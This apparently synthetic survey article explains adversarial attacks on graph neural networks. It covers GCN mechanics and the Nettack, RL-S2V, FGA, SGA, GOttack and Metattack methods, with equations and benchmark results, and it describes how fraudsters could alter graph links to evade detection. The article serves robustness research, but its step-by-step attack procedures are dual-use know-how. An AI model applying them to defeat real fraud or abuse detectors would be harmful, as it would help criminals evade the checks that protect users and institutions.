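# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks: what has been tested, on which data, and what it means for security systems

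## How a graph neural network classifies, and what an attack on it changes

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies an item by combining the item's own data with the data of the items it is linked to. A social network, for example, can look for fake accounts with a GNN that takes in each account's profile and activity along with those of its friends. An account whose friends are mostly ordinary users will then tend to be classified as ordinary. This helps the operator, since plausible friends are harder to acquire than a plausible profile, but it also lets a fraudster influence an account's classification through the accounts it is linked to. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes carry features, describes a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts and alters them to change the classification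 of another account that he does not control. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from credit scoring, in which fraudsters fake connections to customers with good credit.

### The graph and the formula

A graph is a set of nodes (here the accounts) and a set of edges (here the friendships). Two matrices describe it. The feature matrix $X$ has a row for each node and a column for each feature, such as whether a given word occurs in the profile. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for each node, and its entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. Most attacks change entries of $A$, $X$, or both. Others add new nodes with their own edges, which is called node injection.

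The GNN that attack research usually takes as its subject is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, defined for undirected graphs. Each layer of a GCN computes

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

$H^{(l)}$ is the table of node representations that enters layer $l$, with one row per node. For the first layer, it is $X$. $\tilde A$ is $A$ plus the identity matrix, which gives every node an edge to itself so that the layer uses the node's own data as well as its neighbors'. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, where a node's degree is its number of edges, including the self-edge. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with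 zero.

The layer multiplies every node's row by the same weight matrix $W^{(l)}$, then replaces each row with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours' rows. Neighbour $j$ enters the sum for node $i$ with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$, where $\tilde d$ is the degree. These averaging weights depend only on the graph and don't change during training. Neighbours with few edges count more, so one of degree 4 has five times the weight of one of degree 100.

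One layer brings in information from a node's direct neighbours, and a second adds information from the neighbours' neighbours. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) note in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* that two layers are the most common choice, because in deeper GCNs the representations of different nodes tend to become too similar. After the last layer, a function called softmax turns each node's output into probabilities over the possible labels.

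Kipf and Welling also measured how much the edges contribute to accuracy. Their best-known test used Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers with 5,429 citation links, where the task is to predict which of seven subjects a paper belongs to. Trained on 20 labelled papers per subject, the GCN labelled 81.5% of the test papers correctly, compared with 55.1% for a network without the neighbour averaging. The figures were 70.3% and 46.5% on Citeseer, another citation network, and 79.0% and 71.4% on Pubmed, where the gap was smaller. An attacker who can alter the links can put this added accuracy at risk.

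In node classification, the model predicts a label for each node in one graph, such as the subject of each paper in a large network. In graph classification, it receives many separate graphs and predicts one label for each, usually after pooling the node representations into a single one. A malware detector may work this way, with each program as a graph. Because nodes in the same graph depend on one another, an attacker who alters one node, such as an account, can change the label of another. Altering one program's graph does not change the model's input for any other program.

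Experiments also differ in what the model has access to during training. The Cora experiment is transductive, meaning that the test papers and their citations are in the graph during training and only their labels are missing. In inductive learning, the model labels nodes that were absent during training, such as new accounts on a social network. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) calls inductive learning the most realistic setting, but nearly all the node-level attack papers it surveys use the transductive one.

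### Why averaging over neighbours works

The usual explanation is homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (Ma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) measures it as the fraction of edges that join two nodes with the same label. A graph with a low fraction is heterophilous.

*Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification* (Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath, 2021) analyses the effect of averaging features over neighbours in a random graph with two classes of about equal size, where the features of each class scatter around that class's own mean. Averaging moves the class means closer together, because some of a node's neighbours belong to the other class. If $p$ is the probability of an edge within a class and $q$ the probability of an edge between classes, the distance between the means is multiplied by $(p-q)/(p+q)$. But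 averaging also reduces noise, dividing the variance by roughly the number of neighbours. Suppose each node has 25 neighbours and four in five share its label. The distance between the means falls to 0.6 of its original value and the standard deviation to a fifth, so the classes end up three times as far apart relative to the noise. If only half the neighbours share the label, the means coincide and averaging removes the information that separated the classes.

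Homophily is sufficient here but not strictly necessary. A GCN needs nodes with the same label to have similar neighbourhoods. Ma and colleagues give the example of a graph in which blue nodes link only to orange nodes, and orange only to blue. Averaging swaps the two groups' features, but the groups stay perfectly separable. On Chameleon and Squirrel, two graphs where only about 22% of edges connect nodes with the same label, their tuned GCN reached 68.0% and 54.5% accuracy, against 48.1% and 31.7% for a network that used features alone.

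A toy model shows how added edges exploit the averaging. Each node has a single number, and the sign of the plain average over a node and its neighbours decides its label. A node at +1 with two neighbours at +1 has an average of +1. If an attacker adds an edge to a node at −3, the average becomes $(1+1+1-3)/4=0$. A second such edge brings it to $(3-6)/5=-0.6$, and the label flips. If the node had started with 20 neighbours at +1, the attacker would have needed eight such edges. Seven would bring the average only to zero, and the eighth would bring it to $(21-24)/29\approx-0.1$.

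The choice of neighbour also matters. If the new neighbours have the value −1 instead of −3, flipping the first node takes four edges instead of two. The attacker could also leave the edges alone and change one existing neighbour's features from +1 to −3, as in the hijacked-account case from the beginning. This gives $(1+1-3)/3\approx-0.33$ and flips the label. A real GCN has hundreds of features, two rounds of averaging and unequal weights, but having many neighbours still protects a node. For a single GCN layer, and under assumptions about how neighbours arise, Ma and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance that a node's representation strays a given distance from the average for its class. The bound shrinks exponentially as the node's degree grows. However, the theorem concerns chance variation, so it doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately picks the worst neighbours.

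### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training looks for parameters that make the model's loss small, the loss being a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. An attack looks for a graph that makes the loss large. In the general form that Sun and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both use, up to notation, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\hat G\in\Phi(G)}\;\sum_{u\in V_t}\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)_u,\;y_u\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big).$$

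Here $G=(A,X)$ is the clean graph and $\hat G=(\hat A,\hat X)$ the changed one; $V_t$ is the set of nodes that the attacker wants the model to get wrong, $y_u$ is the correct label of node $u$, $\ell$ is the loss on one node, and $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The model under attack is the victim model. $\Phi(G)$ is the set of graphs the attacker may choose from, and a budget $\Delta$ normally defines it:

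$$\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-\hat A_{uv}|+\sum_{u,i}|X_{ui}-\hat X_{ui}|\le\Delta.$$

When edges and features are all zeros and ones, as in the experiments of Zügner and colleagues, the left-hand side is the number of edges and feature entries the attacker has flipped.

The number of possible attacks grows quickly with the number of edges an attacker may change. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so there are 3.7 million ways to change one edge and nearly seven trillion ways to change two. An attacker also can't take a small step in the direction of a gradient, as one can with an image, because an edge is either present or absent. Published attacks therefore approximate the best set of changes, for instance by using gradients to rank candidate changes and then making the highest-ranked ones one at a time.

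The difference between evasion and poisoning is which graph the model trains on, written $G'$. In an evasion attack, the operator trains the model on the clean graph ($G'=G$), and the attacker changes the graph afterwards, when the parameters are fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph first, and the model trains on the changed graph ($G'=\hat G$). Poisoning is harder to compute because every candidate change also alters the parameters that the attacker is trying to exploit.

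The same changed graph can be used to test both evasion and poisoning. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) train a victim model, pick target nodes that it classifies correctly, and compute the attack. They then score the changed graph with the original model to test evasion, and with a model retrained on the changed graph to test poisoning. For a GCN on Cora and a budget of one edge, Zügner and colleagues' Nettack attack caused errors on 29.6% of targets in the evasion test and 33.5% in the poisoning test. Some of that difference may be due to retraining itself, because two training runs seldom agree on every node.

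Evasion results are hard to interpret in the transductive setting because, if all the test nodes are in the training graph, only the attacker's change can differ at test time. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) prove that a model that stores the clean graph and substitutes it for whatever graph arrives later is perfectly robust to evasion and loses no accuracy. Such a model would be impractical because it would also ignore legitimate changes, such as a new friendship. But they found a trained network that behaved almost this way, and traced most of the robustness reported for an earlier defence to information about the clean test nodes that had leaked into training. *EvA* (2025), which presents a newer attack, also objects to this false robustness. Zügner and colleagues had instead regarded poisoning as the realistic case, because a transductive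 model has to train on the graph it will label.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, the graph and the training labels. A grey-box attacker has the training data and its labels but not the parameters, and can use the data to train a surrogate model, compute the changes on it, and then apply them to the victim model. Success depends on whether changes that fool the surrogate also fool the victim. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the training labels but, as Jin and colleagues define it, can still read $A$ and $X$ and query the model for its outputs. That is much more access than an outsider to a bank or a social network would normally have. White-box access is even rarer in practice, but it is useful for finding the worst case.

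Attacks differ in which nodes they aim to misclassify, the set $V_t$. A targeted attack aims at one node or a few, while a global attack, which many papers call untargeted, tries to lower accuracy over all the test nodes. Zügner and colleagues divide targeted attacks into direct attacks, which change the target's own edges or features, and influencer attacks, which change only other nodes.

The budget treats every edge as equally easy to change, which is seldom true for a real attacker. An attacker can send a friend request, for example, but the recipient has to accept it before the edge exists. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) cautions that many attacks assume the attacker can rewrite any edge, which may not be possible in practice.

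### What counts as a small change

A small change is harder to define for a graph than for an image. For images, a rough but workable standard is to limit how much any pixel may change and have a person check that the two pictures look the same. Neither test works for graphs, because the smallest possible change is to add or remove a whole edge, and nobody can judge a network of thousands of nodes by eye.

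Studies usually limit an attack by the number of edges it may change, which can make a large attack look small. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues give the example of Cora-ML, a dataset related to Cora, where a budget of 5% of edges allows 798 changes. The average node has 5.68 edges, so this is enough to cut every link of about 140 average nodes. Gosch and colleagues propose also limiting the changes around each node.

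Zügner and colleagues saw early on that limiting the number of changes might not be enough, so they also required the changed graph to keep a similar degree distribution, meaning the proportions of nodes with few and with many edges. This constraint is weak. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) points out that repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two random edges can rewire the whole graph without changing any node's degree. Shuffling the features among the nodes also preserves the degrees but changes what the graph means, according to *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022). *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) drops the constraint, on the grounds that it is one arbitrary property among many and barely weakens an attack.

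Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, tested four such statistical measures on Cora. They had an existing attack propose four times as many edges as the budget allowed, then kept the ones that changed a given measure least. The noticeability scores fell by 64% to 100%, and the attacks lost at most two percentage points of their effect. The measures also did poorly on small attacks, with scores staying near zero until the attacker had added 5% to 12% of the graph's original number of edges. Jo and colleagues instead propose a trained detector that scores each edge, which better reflects what a competent defender would do.

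A change to an image counts as adversarial only if the image still shows the same thing, but it is often unclear whether a change to a graph leaves the correct label the same. If an account gains enough fraudulent friends, "fraudulent" may become the best guess for its label. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues examined this on synthetic graphs, where they could calculate a node's most likely label before and after each change. For most nodes, the most likely label had changed in a large fraction of the graphs that commonly used attack budgets allow. Every GNN they examined kept predicting the old label for some of these graphs, which a conventional test would have counted as robustness.

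## Controlled experiments on single nodes

Two groups working in parallel began research on targeted attacks against GNNs in 2018. Zügner and colleagues wrote Nettack, a program that searches for the few changes that most damage one node's classification. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to carry out the attack, using only the victim model's outputs as feedback.

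Many of these experiments measure success by the classification margin. If $Z_{v,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for node $v$, and $y$ is the correct class, the margin is

$$m_v=Z_{v,y}-\max_{c\neq y}Z_{v,c}.$$

If a model gives a node's correct class a probability of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2, its margin on that node is 0.5. A margin below zero means the model misclassifies the node. A targeted attack tries to push the margin of one chosen node below zero within its budget.

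### How Nettack chooses its changes

An exact poisoning attack would have to retrain the GCN for every candidate change. Nettack avoids this with a simpler surrogate model. Write $S=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$ for the matrix that does the averaging in a GCN. Once the non-linear function $\sigma$ is gone from a two-layer GCN, its two weight matrices merge into one:

$$\text{softmax}\big(S\,\sigma(SXW^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big)\;\longrightarrow\;\text{softmax}\big(S^2XW\big).$$

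The softmax can go too, because it doesn't affect which class is ahead. The attacker trains $W$ once, on the clean graph, and then tries to make the following quantity as large as possible for the target $v$:

$$\mathcal L_s=\max_{c\neq y}\,[S^2XW]_{vc}-[S^2XW]_{vy}.$$

This is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. It is like the margin with its sign reversed, but it uses raw scores instead of probabilities. When it is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

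1. List every edge and every feature entry that the attacker may flip.
2. For each one, compute the value that $\mathcal L_s$ would have after the flip.
3. Make the flip with the highest value.
4. Go back to the first step with the changed graph, until the budget is spent.

The method is fast, but because it is greedy, it can miss two changes that only work well together. The prediction for $v$ depends on a single row of $S^2$, and most of that row is zero because two layers reach only two steps from the target. Adding an edge between nodes $m$ and $n$ affects the row only through their degrees and the paths that run through them. Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry in constant time, without multiplying the matrices again. Feature changes are even easier to evaluate. If $c$ is the leading wrong class, setting feature $i$ of node $u$ from 0 to 1 adds exactly $[S^2]_{vu}(W_{ic}-W_{iy})$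 to the lead. The first factor measures how strongly $u$'s features affect the target, and the second measures how much more the feature adds to the wrong class's score than to the right one's.

Two tests decide which flips Nettack may consider. The first concerns the degree distribution. It fits a power law, $p(d)\propto d^{-\alpha}$, to the degrees of the clean graph, to those of the changed graph, and to the two sets pooled. With $\ell$ for the log-likelihood of each fit, the changed graph passes if

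$$\Lambda=2\,(\ell_{\text{clean}}+\ell_{\text{changed}}-\ell_{\text{pooled}})<0.004.$$

The threshold corresponds to a p-value of 0.95, where a statistician would normally use 0.05. A test this strict would flag 95% of pairs of samples drawn from the same distribution. It still barely weakens an attack, because it checks only node degrees.

The second test keeps an attacker from adding a word to a paper where it would look out of place. Let $F_u$ be the set of words already in paper $u$. Let $E_{ij}$ be 1 if words $i$ and $j$ occur together in some paper, and let $d_j$ be the number of different words that occur with $j$. Nettack may add word $i$ only if

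$$\frac{1}{|F_u|}\sum_{j\in F_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}>\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is half the highest value the left-hand side could reach. This is the probability of arriving at word $i$ in one random step from a word in the paper. Removing words is always allowed, since it creates no new combinations. When Zügner and colleagues switched the tests off, the most frequent changes included the word "david" for papers on neural networks and "chemical" for papers on probabilistic models, neither of which occurred in any paper of that class.

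### What Nettack achieved

The experiments used two citation networks, Cora-ML (2,810 papers) and Citeseer (2,110), and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 American political blogs with two classes. For each of five random splits, Zügner and colleagues picked 40 targets that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest, and twenty at random. Because half the targets are extreme cases, the averages don't describe a typical node. The budget was the target's degree plus two. In the influencer attacks, Nettack could modify only five randomly chosen neighbours of the target.

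After each attack, the researchers retrained the GCN, Column Network (CLN) and DeepWalk on the changed graph. CLN, like the GCN, combines data from neighbours, while DeepWalk learns from random walks along the edges and ignores node features. The random baseline in the table adds edges from the target to nodes of other classes.

| Dataset | Victim model | Clean graph | Nettack, direct | Nettack, through neighbours | Random edges |
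|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 90% | 1% | 67% | 61% |
| Cora-ML | CLN | 84% | 17% | 68% | 52% |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 82% | 2% | 59% | 46% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 88% | 2% | 62% | 60% |
| Citeseer | CLN | 76% | 20% | 54% | 52% |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 71% | 1% | 48% | 38% |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 93% | 6% | 86% | 36% |
| PolBlogs | CLN | 92% | 47% | 62% | 56% |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 63% | 6% | 91% | 30% |

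*Share of target nodes still classified correctly, from Zügner and colleagues.*

The direct attack fooled the GCN on almost every target, and changes computed on the surrogate also worked against DeepWalk, which has a quite different design. CLN was more robust, especially on PolBlogs. Attacks through neighbours were much weaker. In one case, DeepWalk performed better on PolBlogs after the attack (91%) than before it (63%), so that result is poor evidence of whether the attack works.

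The budget explains part of the success. An attacker allowed to make more changes than the target has neighbours can add enough new neighbours to outnumber the original ones. This takes little skill on PolBlogs, where the average blog has 27 links and random links to blogs of the other camp reduced the GCN's accuracy from 93% to 36%. The choice of edges matters a great deal on Cora-ML, where the GCN classified 61% of the targets correctly after random edge changes but only 1% after Nettack's. When Ngo and colleagues let Nettack change only one edge, the GCN still classified most of its Cora targets correctly.

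Allowing more changes to nodes with more edges also hides how much a large neighbourhood protects a node. Nettack left 0.3% of targets with one to five edges correctly classified, compared with 5% of those with more than 100 edges, but it made over 100 changes for each target in the second group.

### Learning an attack from the victim's answers

Nettack needs the training labels to fit its surrogate. The attack by Dai and colleagues, RL-S2V, can do without them, and Jin and colleagues name it as the first to use reinforcement learning against graph models in the black-box setting. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Here the parts are:

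- **State:** the target node together with the graph as changed so far.
- **Action:** adding or deleting one edge.
- **Reward:** nothing until the agent has used up its budget of $m$ edges, then $+1$ if the victim model gets the target wrong and $-1$ if it gets it right.

The agent learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the final reward it can still reach if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. At the optimum, this function satisfies

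$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\max_{a'}Q^*(s_{t+1},a'),$$

and the agent attacks by taking whichever action has the highest value. Scoring every pair of nodes would be hopeless on a large graph, since 2.4 million nodes make 2.8 trillion pairs. RL-S2V therefore picks one end of the edge first and then the other, which takes at most two scores per node. A GNN computes the scores from the structure around each node. Because Dai and colleagues train one function for all targets, it can also attack targets on which it has never queried the victim.

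RL-S2V was first tested on graph classification, where the victim model had to classify random graphs by whether they consisted of one, two or three disconnected pieces. A simple program can count the pieces, so the attacker can be restricted to changes that leave the correct label the same, which is impossible to guarantee on a citation network. On graphs of 90 to 100 nodes, RL-S2V reduced the victim's accuracy from at least 94.6% to between 64% and 66%. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 42.9% when the victim used two rounds of neighbour aggregation, but only from 99.1% to 91.3% when it used five.

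"Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data" tested node-classification attacks on a GCN using three citation graphs (Citeseer, Cora and Pubmed) and a graph called Finance, which holds one day of transactions from an e-commerce business. On Finance, the GCN had to tell normal transactions from abnormal ones. The graph has 8,101,757 edges and 2,382,980 nodes, about 900 times as many nodes as Cora, and the nodes represent buyers, sellers and credit cards. Four of the paper's seven authors worked at Ant Financial, the Chinese payments company. The paper was one of the first two in the field, so research included fraud-related data as well as citation data from the start.

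The attacker's budget was much tighter than Nettack's. It could delete one edge within two steps of the target and could add nothing. Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 71.2% on Cora, from 71.6% to 62.7% on Citeseer, from 79.9% to 72.8% on Pubmed and from 88.7% to 85.4% on Finance. Dai and colleagues also tried every permitted deletion, and the worst possible result on Finance was 85.2%. RL-S2V was therefore nearly as damaging as the budget allowed, and the small drop reflects that budget. Deleting a random edge lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points. On a second set of Finance targets, which the agent attacked without querying the victim, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 89.1%.

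The Finance result is useful early evidence, but the experiment didn't simulate fraud. A criminal would more naturally add connections, for instance to customers with good credit, than delete them. The agent also needs to see the target model's predictions on many trial attacks while it learns, and a payment company has good reason to withhold those. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) reports that a later attack, ReWatt, outperformed RL-S2V. ReWatt's creators attribute this partly to a better balance between adding and removing edges.

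### Attacks that follow the gradient

In experiments by Dai and colleagues, a much simpler method with white-box access did about as well as RL-S2V. It treats the entries of the adjacency matrix as continuous values between 0 and 1, computes how fast the loss would rise with each one, and flips the edges for which it would rise fastest. On Cora, this method lowered the GCN's accuracy to 71.3%, compared with 71.2% for RL-S2V.

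The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA), which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, published a few months later, applies the same idea one edge at a time. It trains a GCN and computes, for every pair of nodes,

$$g_{ij}=\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial A_{ij}},$$

where $L_t$ is the loss on the target. A positive value means that adding the edge should hurt the prediction, and a negative one that deleting it should. FGA flips the pair with the largest absolute value, leaving out pairs where the flip is impossible (an edge that already exists can't be added). It then computes all the gradients again for the changed graph.

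Chen and colleagues present FGA partly as a privacy tool that could help users hide from network analysis. They allowed up to 20 changed links per target, whatever its degree. On Cora, the direct version of FGA fooled a retrained GCN on every target with an average of 3.2 changes, while Nettack fooled it on 92.9% with an average of 6.1. Because this budget did not grow with the target's degree, as Nettack's usually does, the results also show that well-connected nodes are harder to attack. Among the 40 best-connected blogs in PolBlogs, direct FGA succeeded on 45% of targets and Nettack on 10%, compared with 86% and 83% for ordinary targets.

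FGA has not outperformed Nettack in every experiment. In *GOttack*, Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025) found that Nettack did better on all five of their datasets when the attack could change only one edge and the victim model was a GCN.

The gradient can misjudge the effect of flipping an edge. It gives the slope at the current value, but a flip changes the edge's entry in the adjacency matrix by a whole unit, and the slope may change on the way. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, give the example of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its value rises by 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient that software computes at $x=0$ is 0.

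Averaging over neighbours causes the same problem. Take the toy model in which a node at +1 with two neighbours at +1 gains an edge to a node at −3, and suppose the new edge could have any weight $a$ from 0 to 1. The average is then

$$f(a)=\frac{3-3a}{3+a},\qquad f'(a)=\frac{-12}{(3+a)^2}.$$

At $a=0$ the slope is $-4/3$, so the gradient predicts that the full edge will bring the average from 1 to $-1/3$ and flip the label. But $f(1)=0$, and the label doesn't flip. The new neighbour also increases the number of nodes in the average, which dilutes its effect, and the slope at zero misses most of this dilution. When Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against true changes in the loss, some gradients had the wrong sign. Nettack avoids the error by computing its surrogate's loss after each candidate change.

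Wu and colleagues instead correct the gradient using integrated gradients, a method that averages the slope at many points between the two values. In the toy model, the average slope between $a=0$ and $a=1$ is exactly $-1$, the true change. On a real graph, they vary the whole matrix together, starting from all zeros or all ones, so the result is an approximation. In the example they show, the result with 20 steps was close to a brute-force calculation.

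The correction made little difference to the number of successful attacks, mainly because attacks guided by plain gradients already succeeded on almost every target. An inaccurate ranking of edges matters less when changing any of many different edges would work. On 100 random targets from Cora-ML, the attack failed on 4% when guided by plain gradients and on none when guided by integrated gradients. In a second comparison, on 40 targets, the results of Nettack and the gradient methods differed by at most one node on either citation network.

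Wu and colleagues found that the successful attacks mostly add edges, connecting the target to nodes with different features and labels. In one case, Nettack attacked a Cora-ML paper that had three links by cutting a link to a paper with similar vocabulary and adding links to two papers that shared no words with the target. Removing every edge between papers with no words in common, before training, raised the GCN's accuracy on Nettack's targets from 2.5% to 60%. None of the attacks in that test was designed to account for the filter.

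### Searching less of the graph

Nettack and FGA both consider far more edges than they need to, because a two-layer model's prediction for a node depends only on nodes within two steps of it. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020) presents the Simplified Gradient-based Attack (SGA), which uses the same linear surrogate as Nettack but works only on this neighbourhood. This approach requires a single target, since an attack on accuracy over a whole graph cannot be limited to a small neighbourhood.

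Deleting edges within the neighbourhood is straightforward, but the best nodes to connect to are usually outside it. SGA uses the surrogate to find the most probable wrong class for the target, ranks the nodes of that class by gradient, and adds only the top-ranked ones to its search, one per edge in the budget. It then flips one edge at a time, recomputing after each flip. Neural networks often give the correct class a probability of almost 1, which makes the gradient nearly vanish, so SGA divides the scores by 5 before the softmax to restore a usable gradient.

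On Pubmed, SGA took 0.02 seconds per direct attack and Nettack took 39.5 seconds, so SGA was nearly 2,000 times faster. These times exclude training the surrogate model. Alom and colleagues, using other hardware, timed both attacks from end to end on the same dataset. SGA took 68 seconds and Nettack took 244, a difference of less than four times.

SGA's ability to attack large graphs matters more than its speed. It could attack a graph of Reddit posts with 232,965 nodes and 11.7 million edges, on which Nettack failed to finish. The direct attack reduced a retrained GCN's accuracy on the 1,000 targets from 93.6% to 5.4%. Li and colleagues set the budget equal to the target's degree, which averages almost 100 on this graph. When SGA could change only the edges of the target's neighbours, the GCN's accuracy was still 83.6%. On Cora, the direct attack reduced accuracy to 2.1% for a GCN and 25.8%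 for GraphSAGE, another GNN. Li and colleagues suggest that GraphSAGE did better because it keeps a node's own features separate from those of its neighbours, and the attack changes no features.

GOttack instead narrows the search by the candidate nodes' positions in the graph. Alom and colleagues list the 30 patterns that up to five connected nodes can form, which contain 73 distinct positions, called orbits. For each node, they count how often it occupies each orbit. Orbits 15 and 18 are at the tips of five-node patterns, three or four edges away from another tip. GOttack keeps only the nodes whose two most frequent orbits are 15 and 18, roughly 23% of all nodes, and chooses among them with Nettack's surrogate loss. Alom and colleagues reason that in a homophilous graph, nodes on the periphery tend to be far from the target and so are likely to have a different label.

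The rule is based on how existing attacks behave. On Cora, 24% of nodes fit the description, but 77% of Nettack's first changes involved them. On PolBlogs, the figures were 9.4% and 97.5%. The gap was much smaller on Pubmed, at 20% and 25%. On BlogCatalog, where only 40% of edges join nodes with the same label, the figures were 3.25% and 2.5%. The word "universal" in the paper's title is therefore too broad for these results.

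GOttack's advantage in success rate is also slight. When attacks could change one edge, it produced the highest error rate, alone or tied, in seven of 15 combinations of dataset and model. Each rate comes from 200 targets, so one target changes it by half a percentage point, and GOttack led by more than one point in only one of the seven. The overall rates in the paper, 52.1% for GOttack and 47.0% for Nettack, are medians. SGA has the highest mean over the same 15 results, at 46.3%, followed by GOttack at 45.9% and Nettack at 44.8%. On BlogCatalog, GOttack took 56% as long to run as Nettack, but FGA and SGA were faster than both.

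GOttack assumes access to the complete graph and the training labels. Alom and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but point out that the links are often public in social networks, academic citations and cryptocurrency transactions. Nettack can work with less of the graph. When Zügner and colleagues gave it only the tenth of the Cora network closest to the target, its direct attack still did significant damage, though it needed more changes.

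## Controlled experiments on whole graphs

A global attack has one budget for the whole graph, so a budget that sounds large can allow few changes per node. On Citeseer, 5% of the edges is 188 changes for 2,110 papers, or about one for every eleven papers. Nettack, by comparison, could make more changes to a single target than the target had links. A global attacker therefore needs changes that each harm many nodes, or a good way of choosing which nodes to target.

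### Metattack: differentiating through training

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, presented the first poisoning attack on a GNN's accuracy over a whole graph. Later work calls it Metattack. The model uses the same weights for every node, so a graph that leads training to bad weights can harm all of them. The attacker has to solve a problem with two levels:

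$$\max_{\hat A\in\Phi(A)}\;\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(\hat A),\hat A\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\theta^*(\hat A)=\arg\min_\theta\,\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\hat A).$$

The inner level is the operator's training run, and the outer level is the attacker's search for a graph that makes the loss $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ high after training. Nettack avoids the inner level by keeping its surrogate's weights fixed. Metattack includes the inner level and treats the adjacency matrix like a hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate that normally stays fixed while the weights change.

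If training consists of $T$ gradient steps with learning rate $\alpha$,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A),$$

then the final weights $\theta_T$ are a differentiable function of $A$. The chain rule gives the effect of an edge on the attacker's loss after training:

$$\frac{d\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{dA}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}.$$

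The term $\partial\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}/\partial A$ is the effect of the edge on a model with fixed weights, which is all that FGA measures. The product after it is the effect of the edge on the weights themselves. To compute $d\theta_T/dA$, the software works back through every training step, using

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA}=\frac{d\theta_t}{dA}-\alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A).$$

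Zügner and Günnemann call the result a meta-gradient. Metattack multiplies each entry by $1-2A_{uv}$, which reverses the sign for existing edges because the attacker can only delete those. It then adds or deletes the edge between the pair of nodes with the highest score, retrains the surrogate from new random weights, and repeats until it reaches the allowed number of changes. The surrogate is Nettack's linear model with the softmax kept. Each training run in the main experiments had 100 steps. With 5% of the edges changed on Cora-ML, Metattack raised the error rate of a retrained GCN from 16.6% to 24.5%. A simplified version that didn't work back through the training steps, and instead treated the final weights as independent of the graph, raised it to only 17.2%.

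The attacker wants $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ to be the loss on the unlabelled nodes but doesn't have their labels. One option is to raise the loss on the training nodes and hope that the model fails on the other nodes too. A variant called Meta-Self, which usually did better, trains a surrogate on the clean graph and uses it to predict a label for every unlabelled node. It then computes $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ as if these pseudo-labels were correct, though the surrogate still trains only on real labels. Mistakes in the pseudo-labels did little to weaken the attack. When Zügner and Günnemann used the true labels instead, the GCN's error rate was lower on Cora-ML (21.0%), almost the same on Citeseer and about three points higher on PolBlogs.

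Meta-Self also raised the GCN's error rate from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer and from 6.4% to 22.5% on PolBlogs, again with 5% of the edges changed. On Cora-ML, changing 1% of the edges left the error rate almost unchanged at 17.0%, while changing 10% raised it to 34.5%. These increases are much smaller than those for Nettack's targets, but on Citeseer, a 5% budget still left the GCN less accurate than a logistic regression that used only the words in each paper and ignored the links.

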